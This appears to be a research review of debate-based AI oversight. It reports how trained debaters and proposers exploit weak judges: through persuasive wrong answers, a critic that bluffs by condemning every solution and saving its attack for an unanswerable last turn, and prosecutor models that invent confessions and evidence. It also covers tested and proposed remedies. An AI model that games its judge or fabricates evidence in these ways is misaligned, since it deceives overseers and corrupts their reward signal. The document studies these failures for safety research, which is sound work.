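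A weak critique included several small cases but no counterexample, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. For one of these cases, a star with two arms of one point each, the formula gives 6, and the weak critique's calculation also gave 6. A stronger critique's calculation gave 4. That critique concluded that the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to 0%.

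The correct answer is 5. The first step reaches an outer point, the second returns to the center, and reaching the other outer point takes three more steps on average. So both critiques contained miscalculations, although the stronger one was right to reject the formula. The judge answered in a single word, so it had little chance to check the arithmetic and may have been responding to something that only looked like a counterexample. Selection lowered accuracy on another problem, where even the selected critiques contained no working counterexample.

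Arcadia Alignment found that, on average, an ordinary prompted critic was about as useful as an optimized one. This seems to conflict with the results of Kenton and colleagues. In their early experiments, training a proposer against a frozen critic worked no better than training it with no critic, and they conclude that the proposer and critic must train together.

One likely explanation is the amount of pressure on the proposer. Choosing the best of 20 solutions makes any particular solution at most 20 times as likely. If one solution in 10,000 impersonated the judge, selection could raise this to at most one in 500. Reinforcement learning can repeat the increase at every update, and it brought impersonation to 90% in Kenton and colleagues' baseline. With enough training, a proposer may also learn to exploit a frozen critic and a frozen judge together, since they are still a fixed target.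 Arcadia Alignment also suggests that optimizing the critic may help only once the proposer has started to exploit the unoptimized critic.

Averaging may be just as important. It accounted for most of the benefit of extra critiques in Arcadia Alignment's data. The group represented the unoptimized critic by the average effect of 50 critiques on each solution, but in Kenton and colleagues' training method, the proposer's reward for a solution depends on a single critique. A frozen critic might therefore have done better in training if each solution had faced several of its critiques.

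The models also differed. Sonnet 4.6 was much stronger than the judges it argued before. Kenton and colleagues say only that their frozen critics were models accessed through an API, so those critics may have known little that the judge couldn't work out.

The type of judge is a less convincing explanation. A critic can help more when the judge answers in one word than when it reasons through the problem. But when Arcadia Alignment let the judge reason on the programming problems, optimizing the critic still made little difference.

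The study used only 28 questions, so it could also have missed a modest benefit from optimization, and its researchers call their result inconclusive. A more direct test would train a proposer for many steps against a strong frozen critic, average several critiques per solution, and compare the result with that of training both players.

### When a critic makes the reward more accurate

Training can improve a proposer only if the judge's verdicts contain some information about which answers are right. Before any training, Elasky and colleagues measured how much a critic adds to this information. They asked weaker models to label stronger models' answers as correct or incorrect. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer.

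*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account of the same project, adds mathematics and reports eight combinations of task and models. Judges are scored by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by accepting every answer. A perfect judge scores 1.

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Answer and its author's defense | Full debate |
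|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
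| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues mainly compare debate with open consultancy (the second column of scores), and debate was significantly better in five of the eight cases. But in the gpt-oss result on mathematics, the judge did worse with the author's defense than with the answer alone (the first column), and debate only brought it back to the answer-only level. The answer-only column is the closest match to Kenton and colleagues' baseline, and debate clearly beats it in only about half the rows.

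In the original five pairings, debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers and the judge checked what the critic said. The gpt-oss pair on programming problems met neither condition. Its judge did some checking of its own in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when it had one.

The judges that benefited checked more often, but even they may have relied heavily on the critic. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this drop is unavoidable because critics make mistakes on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge often just approved the critic's opinion. Copying a better-informed critic works while the critic is trying to help, but training a critic to win creates an incentive to mislead a judge that trusts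 it.

Where debate helped in the original study, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This kind of improvement is more useful for training because accepting a wrong answer rewards the mistake, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first speech, and rebuttals added no measurable benefit. On programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't produce the same gain, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain it.

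Julian Michael raised two objections in the comments. The first was that macro-F1 might favor debate, because it gives higher scores to judges that accept and reject in more equal proportions. For example, if half the answers are correct, a judge guessing at random scores 0.50 if it accepts half of them and about 0.40 if it accepts 90%.

In reply, the researchers calculated that this effect accounted for about 1 point of the larger Qwen pair's 14-point gain on code. Plain accuracy also rose significantly in the same five cases, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. However, with a simpler judge prompt, the larger Qwen pair's 14.0-point gain on code fell to 7.3 points.

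Michael's second objection was that a critic who is free to agree is more like a grading assistant than an opponent. The researchers accepted this and said they want to train both this kind of critic and a zero-sum one. Until they do, their results support only asking a capable model for a second opinion. Debate training also needs the critic's arguments to stay useful to the judge after the critic has learned which arguments win.

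### From mathematics to tasks without answer keys

Researchers train debaters on competition mathematics because they can use the answer key to see when accuracy stops rising with the reward. A developer training a model to plan experiments would have no answer key, so they would not see this. They would probably notice if a critic won nearly every debate, but they couldn't easily tell whether a 150-word limit had fixed the problem or only made it less obvious.

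Failures on mathematics are likely to carry over to tasks that are harder to judge. Arcadia Alignment argues that if debate training can't improve answers on verifiable tasks, it almost certainly won't on these. Successes are less certain to carry over, because a step in a calculation is either valid or invalid, and Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve two thirds of the problems without help. They warn that on subjective questions a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from arguments that are merely persuasive or flattering.

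In one respect, their task may have been harder for debate than some open-ended work. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and flawed reasoning sometimes leads to a correct answer. So even after the critic found a real flaw, someone still had to work out the right answer. When a judge reviews the design of an experiment, by contrast, one clearly explained flaw may be enough.

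Studies outside mathematics and programming give mixed evidence, and they mostly test debaters that weren't trained to win. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people more reliably than it helped weaker models. After the debate, they also asked some people about a different claim on the same topic. Accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% before the debate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

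*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* used 68 model-written debates about detective mysteries with known culprits to test four ways of swaying a human judge: anchoring, hidden fallacies, jargon and length. The researchers had to write the length tactic into those debates, but Kenton and colleagues' critic learned it during training with a model as judge. A debater trained with human judges would have the same incentive to learn all four.

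To study tasks without answer keys, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and using a stronger model, kept out of training, to estimate how good the answers are. This could reveal when a proposer is exploiting mistakes that only the weaker judge makes. It would miss mistakes that both models make, which a proposer trained to persuade the weaker judge could also learn to exploit.

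## How trained debaters exploit the judge, and what reduces it

A debater can learn to exploit its judge without planning to deceive anyone. Every judge accepts some wrong answers from the start, and training makes the debater more likely to give answers the judge accepts, including the wrong ones.

### How the judge's errors become the debater's habits

Suppose 30% of a proposer's answers are correct, 60% are obviously wrong and 10% are wrong but convincing. The judge accepts 80% of the correct answers, 20% of the obviously wrong ones and 95% of the wrong but convincing ones. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

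| Rounds of training | Correct | Obviously wrong | Wrong but convincing | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 46% |
| 3 | 63% | 2% | 35% | 84% |
| 10 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 90% |
| 20 | 9% | 0% | 91% | 94% |

Accuracy doubles at first, because the judge is good at rejecting obvious mistakes, and then falls far below its starting level. Acceptance rises throughout, so it doesn't show when accuracy begins to fall. The proposer that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic also improved at first and then declined.

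In this model, the long-run outcome depends only on which kind of answer the judge accepts most often. If the judge accepted 75% of the convincing mistakes instead of 95%, those mistakes would eventually disappear. So a critic only has to make the judge accept convincing mistakes less often than correct answers, even if the judge still accepts many of them.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect with a small model that solved grade-school math problems and judged its own solutions, with no opponent and no answer key. Training raised the judge's acceptance rate from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed.

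That gap has a limit. If a is the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

acceptance − accuracy = (1 − a) f − a m

The gap therefore can't exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length. When models could reason, they solved 76% to 88% of the problems and the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. The gap from judge hacking can be largest on tasks the model usually gets wrong, which include many of the tasks people would want to use debate for.

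Some exploits change only the form of an answer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimizer rewrote a model's instructions to suit a judge that favored certain technical terms. The new instructions made the model open every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those terms, which raised the score but added no content. Other exploits are ordinary mistakes in fluent prose, which are harder to filter out.

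### Judge quality and the gap between judge and debater

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school math problems. The reward came from a judge with fixed weights, which saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and answered yes or no without reasoning first. There was no critic. Wang tested 12 pairings of model and judge.

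In one pairing, a judge with 3 billion parameters accepted 57% of the smaller model's answers to new problems before training and 91% after 150 steps, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. No pairing's average accuracy ever rose by more than 4 percentage points, about the same as the random error with 200 test problems.

The solutions that fooled the judges look ordinary. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly works out that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but adds these up to 31 instead of 41, and the best judge in the study accepts the answer.

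Wang also ran the same training but rewarded correct answers. The larger model then gained 5.4 points, so the judge had caused its failure to improve. The smaller model made no detectable gain even with this reward, so 150 steps may have been too few for it.

The study's main question was what determines how fast and how far the hacking goes. One possibility is the gap in ability between the judge and the model in training, which would force a developer to upgrade the judge every time the model improved. Another is the judge's own quality, in which case a good judge might resist hacking by a range of models.

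The table shows results for the smaller model with five of the judges. The second column gives each judge's quality before training, measured by AUC, the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The acceptance cutoff was set so that each judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

| Judge | Quality (AUC) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Model's accuracy after 150 steps |
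|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within each family of models, training fooled the larger judge less. Size alone is a poor guide across families, since the OLMo-2 judge ended up accepting almost twice as many wrong answers as the Qwen judge of the same size. Over all 12 pairings, better judges were hacked less (a rank correlation of −0.69). Hacking correlated more weakly with the gap (−0.30), and that correlation could be due to chance.

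Two comparisons are also evidence against the gap determining how quickly hacking develops. In one, the 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the 0.5-billion model than the 7-billion judge had over the 1.5-billion model, but hacking reached the same level 2.6 times sooner with the 3-billion judge.

This evidence is suggestive but not decisive. Wang calculates the gap from the judge's quality and the model's accuracy, so the two explanations overlap, and 12 pairings with two to four runs each are too few to separate them formally. The bigger limitation for debate is that nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged. The one smaller judge could solve about as many problems as its model, so it doesn't show what happens when a judge is less capable than the model it judges.

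Kenton and colleagues found that debaters exploited a weakened judge faster. Weakening a judge both lowers its quality and widens the gap between it and the debaters, so this result doesn't show which change caused the faster exploitation.

### A critic that attacked everything

A critic can point out a wrong sum to the judge, but training also rewards the critic for anything else that changes the verdict. Wells and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-30B on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. They compared training with an answer key, a lone consultant, a two-turn debate (solution and critique), and a four-turn debate. In the four-turn debate, the proposer could reply to the critique, and the critic then made a final statement.

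The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. Both forms of debate did better than consultancy and worse than the answer key, as the researchers had expected. But after about 50 steps of the four-turn version, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, calling complete solutions incomplete or below the standard of a proof. It had also learned to agree at first, writing that "the proposal appears correct", and to attack only in its final statement.

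Wells and colleagues blame two features of the rules. One is that the critic can gain only if the judge rejects the solution. If 70% of solutions are correct, a perfectly honest critic wins at most 30% of debates, but a critic that also bluffs the judge into rejecting half of the correct solutions can win 65%.

The other is that the critic speaks last, so the proposer can't answer the final attack. The first critique agreed with the solution and left the rebuttal nothing to answer, so the four turns amount to a solution followed by one unanswered attack.

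These two features can't be the whole explanation, because both were also present in the two-turn debates of Kenton and colleagues, where the judge stayed reliable. Critics in those debates had at most 150 words, while the critics of Wells and colleagues had room for several hundred. The judge used by Kenton and colleagues also reasoned carefully before voting. When Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, the same behavior appeared, but more slowly and more mildly.

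The proposer could still improve because correct solutions kept earning more than wrong ones, but the training signal was weaker. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, so a correct solution earns 0.60 more on average. If the critic's attacks reduce these rates to 30% and 5%, a correct solution still earns 0.25 more, but with one vote per debate, the proposer needs about five times as many comparisons to distinguish this smaller difference from noise. If the judge came to reject everything, the proposer would learn nothing more.

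The result comes from a single random seed, and the researchers had put more effort into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. Kenton and colleagues add that the problems were too easy for Qwen3-30B, which they think is why the researchers limited the length of its reasoning. Some of the accuracy gain may therefore come from learning to fit a solution within that limit.

The critic's change of sides also shows how the judge's view midway through a debate can mislead a debater. Suppose the judge is 90% in favor of the solution after the first critique, and the final attack usually brings this down to 30%. If the proposer checked the judge's view before its rebuttal, it would appear to be winning, with little left to do. But the correct forecast of the judge's final view is 30%, and the rebuttal is the proposer's last chance to warn the judge about the final attack. The judge's view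 changes only after the proposer's last turn, so waiting for a more accurate reading doesn't help.

Rewarding each turn for its immediate effect on the judge would discourage this trick, since agreeing with the solution at first lowers the critic's chance of winning. But it would also discourage honest concessions for the same reason.

### Inventing what the judge asked for

A debater that can see the judge's view can also learn which lie would be most useful. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to act as the prosecutor in criminal trials from the records of London's Old Bailey court. The prosecutor received a list of the evidence and sent three messages to a larger model acting as the court. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the increase in the court's belief that the defendant was guilty. That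 belief started at 50% for a neutral court and 10% for a stubborn one.

With a stubborn court, 100 steps of training raised the average gain in belief from 49 to 86 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37 to 86 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The smaller model invented evidence in 73% of games after training with a neutral court, and in nearly all games after training with a stubborn one. Models also learned to distort real evidence, misstate the burden of proof and tell the court what probability to assign.

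The prosecutor did see the court's view. The published transcripts show that after each message it received the court's probability of guilt and the reasons for it. In a case about a sailor's stolen clothes, the court put the probability at 45% after the first message and explained that it had no eyewitness and no confession. The prosecutor's reasoning repeated this complaint. Its next message presented a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a pub, neither of which was on the list of evidence. (The trials in the collection took place between 1674 and 1913.)

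In another case, the court was already 92% convinced, but the prosecutor still invented bank records and a sworn confession to remove the remaining doubt. Lying carried no penalty, so the prosecutor benefited from even a small increase in the court's belief.

Wei and colleagues didn't test a version in which the court kept its view secret, so it is unclear how much of the fabrication depended on the prosecutor seeing that view. The court was also unusually easy to fool, because it was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, and nobody spoke for the defense. An opponent with the same list could have pointed out that there was no confession. But an opponent doesn't always deter fabrication. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained with a weakened judge made up quotations even though the proposer could reply.

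Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate, because training to persuade apparently made the models worse at telling what the record contained. The researchers asked the models whether fabricated claims from the games were true according to the evidence. The longer the models had trained, the more mistakes they made about the same claims. They also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of a trial than outside it.

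### What might reduce judge hacking

Few remedies have been tested in debate training itself. Most of the evidence comes from models that had no opponent.

| Remedy | Tested in debate training? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Word limits | Yes | The judge stayed reliable on mathematics |
| An extra round for the proposer | Yes | Helped with a weakened judge |
| Penalties for misconduct | No | Cut misconduct by more than half in one-sided persuasion |
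| Penalties for baseless criticism | No, only proposed | Related training of critics with known answers |
| Simultaneous final statements | Only proposed as a remedy | Earlier debates used simultaneous speeches |
| No new arguments at the end | No, only proposed | Used in human debate competitions |
| Paying for another round | No, only proposed | None from training |
| A stronger judge | Yes, in one small comparison | Slower and milder hacking |
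| A judge that answers first | No | Very effective when the judge can solve the problem |
| Retraining the judge | Not as a defense against trained debaters | Mixed results outside debate |

### Penalties

Wei and colleagues compared several ways to keep their prosecutors honest. They first listed the permitted and forbidden strategies in the prompt, which reduced misconduct by 6% to 14% before reinforcement learning began. Training on honest examples written by a stronger model reduced it by 45% for the smaller model and 16% for the larger one. But both effects faded once training again rewarded only persuasion. In one case, the model's reasoning contained a promise to make no false claims, followed by a plan to present an invented letter.

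Adding a penalty to the reward had a more lasting effect. A separate model checked each game for 11 kinds of misconduct, and the prosecutor's reward fell by 0.3 for each kind it used. After 200 steps, the average number of kinds of misconduct per game had fallen by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger. When training also started from the honest examples, the reductions were 72% and 61%.

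The penalty also limited what the models gained from training. With the penalty alone, the court's change in belief grew by only about a quarter, compared with at least three quarters in the original training. But honest persuasion could still work. In the stolen clothes case, a prosecutor trained with both the examples and the penalty relied on the real evidence, and the court's belief reached 82% after two messages.

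The penalty was better at stopping pressure on the court than at stopping false or distorted evidence. This may be partly because each kind of misconduct counted only once per game, so six fabrications drew the same penalty as one. A prosecutor that gained more than 0.3 from its first fabrication could add the others without further penalty. Penalizing each fabricated claim would close this loophole, but Wei and colleagues didn't try it.

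Teaching the models to recognize fabricated claims made them almost perfect at it. But they went on fabricating about as much as before, so knowing that a claim was false didn't stop them from using it.

In debate, a penalty like this would work best where there is a record to check against. The checking model had the full list of evidence, which the court lacked. A trainer could similarly check quotations against a story automatically. A critic's claim that a proof is incomplete is much harder to check, because this requires judging the proof.

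Wells and colleagues propose a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can show that a criticism is baseless. It is hard to decide when the proposer has shown this, because the proposer has every reason to call all criticism baseless and the judge has already failed to recognize the critic's bluff.

An unreliable check could also discourage valid criticism. Suppose a bluff adds 0.5 to the critic's expected reward, and the check catches 40% of bluffs. The penalty must then be more than 1.25 to make bluffing unprofitable. If the check also wrongly flags 30% of valid criticisms, a penalty of 1.25 lowers the expected reward for each valid criticism by 0.375. The critic would then do better not to report a real flaw if its expected gain from reporting it, before any penalty, was less than 0.375.

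The closest tested method rewards critics directly for telling right answers from wrong ones. *Critique-RL* (Xi et al., 2026) began with this reward, then rewarded critics for comments that helped another model improve its answer, while preserving their ability to tell right from wrong. A model with 7 billion parameters improved by 9.0% on familiar tasks and 5.7% on new ones. But the critics were cooperating with the other model rather than debating it, and rewarding them for being right requires known answers.

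A simpler way to remove the one-sided incentive is to let the critic agree without losing. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in early experiments, and the results were similar to or worse than those from training without a critic. Other versions could still work better, such as Elasky and colleagues' format, in which both sides can win, but nobody has yet reported training debaters that way.

### Rules about the last word

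Wells and colleagues also suggest having both sides write their final statements at the same time, so that the critic loses the advantage of having the last word. Arnesen and colleagues had already trained debaters with simultaneous speeches, but they made this a fixed part of the format, so their results don't show what difference it made.

If the debaters gave their statements simultaneously, the critic couldn't tailor its attack to the proposer's final words, but it could still save a new accusation for the end, when the proposer couldn't answer. Both debaters might learn to do this.

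*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a proposal by a former competitive debater, recommends two rules from American policy debate. Final speeches may not contain new arguments, and the side that defends the proposition speaks last. The first rule addresses accusations saved for the final speech, if the judge can tell a new argument from a reply to an old one. The second gives the chance to bluff unanswered to the proposer instead of the opposing side, although the first rule would limit this too.

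Other former debaters replied that human competitions are a better guide to what goes wrong. Competitors have learned to speak extremely fast and misuse buzzwords because judges reward both, much as trained models learn whatever their judge rewards.

One reply describes an alternative from earlier debate research, in which either side can give up some of its reward for another round. If a final attack lowers the proposer's chance of winning from 90% to 30%, and answering it would raise that chance to 80%, the proposer should be willing to give up as much as 0.5 in reward to answer. A critic that expects this has less to gain from saving its attack for the end.

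Such a rule would also make the judge's view more useful to the proposer. If the judge has seen through the attack, giving something up in order to reply is a waste, and a probe just before the decision would reveal this. Nobody has tested whether trained debaters would use the option sensibly.

### Better judges

Evidence from Wang, from Wells and colleagues, and from Zhou suggests that a stronger judge reduces hacking but doesn't reliably prevent it. After training taught a 4-billion-parameter model to fool itself, a 14-billion-parameter judge accepted 77% of the wrong answers, up from 57% before training. Requiring three judges from different model families to agree didn't solve the problem either, because a panel fails when its members share a bias.

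Changing how the judge works made a larger difference. When Zhou told a judge to recompute the answer and reject the proposed one if uncertain, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted only 1%, even though it could see the proposed answer throughout. Seeing the proposed solution had apparently led the judge to agree with it.

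For the training reward, Zhou then used a stricter version in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the proposed answer. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over two rounds of training.

This judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself, so it hardly needed a debate. On harder programming problems, writing its own solution first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge somewhat, but it made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse because most of that judge's solutions were wrong. The method therefore works least well when the judge can't solve the problems itself, which is when debate is most needed.

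A judge might still write down its own result for a single disputed step before relying on either debater's. This remains untested in debate training.

Another weakness is that as debaters learn, they produce arguments unlike any the judge has seen. Retraining the judge is meant to address this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that update the judge together with the model it evaluates, some of which train the judge specifically on the model's latest exploits.

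Training judges to resist exploitation has had mixed results so far. In one experiment Wang cites, short trick phrases stopped working on a judge trained to resist them. In another, fine-tuned judges of mathematics were more accurate at first but still easy to exploit. A judge may also improve only on the examples used to correct it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, researchers adjusted a judge's prompt until it agreed with people on 80% of a small sample, but it then agreed with them on only 52% of the full set.

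Retraining a debate judge would require correct verdicts on the debates that fooled it. People could supply these when a debater invented a quotation, because quotations are easy to check. But they might miss a subtle error in a long argument, just as the judge did, and retraining would then reinforce the judge's mistake. The survey also warns that a model and its judge can adapt to each other until the exploitation is harder to see but still there.
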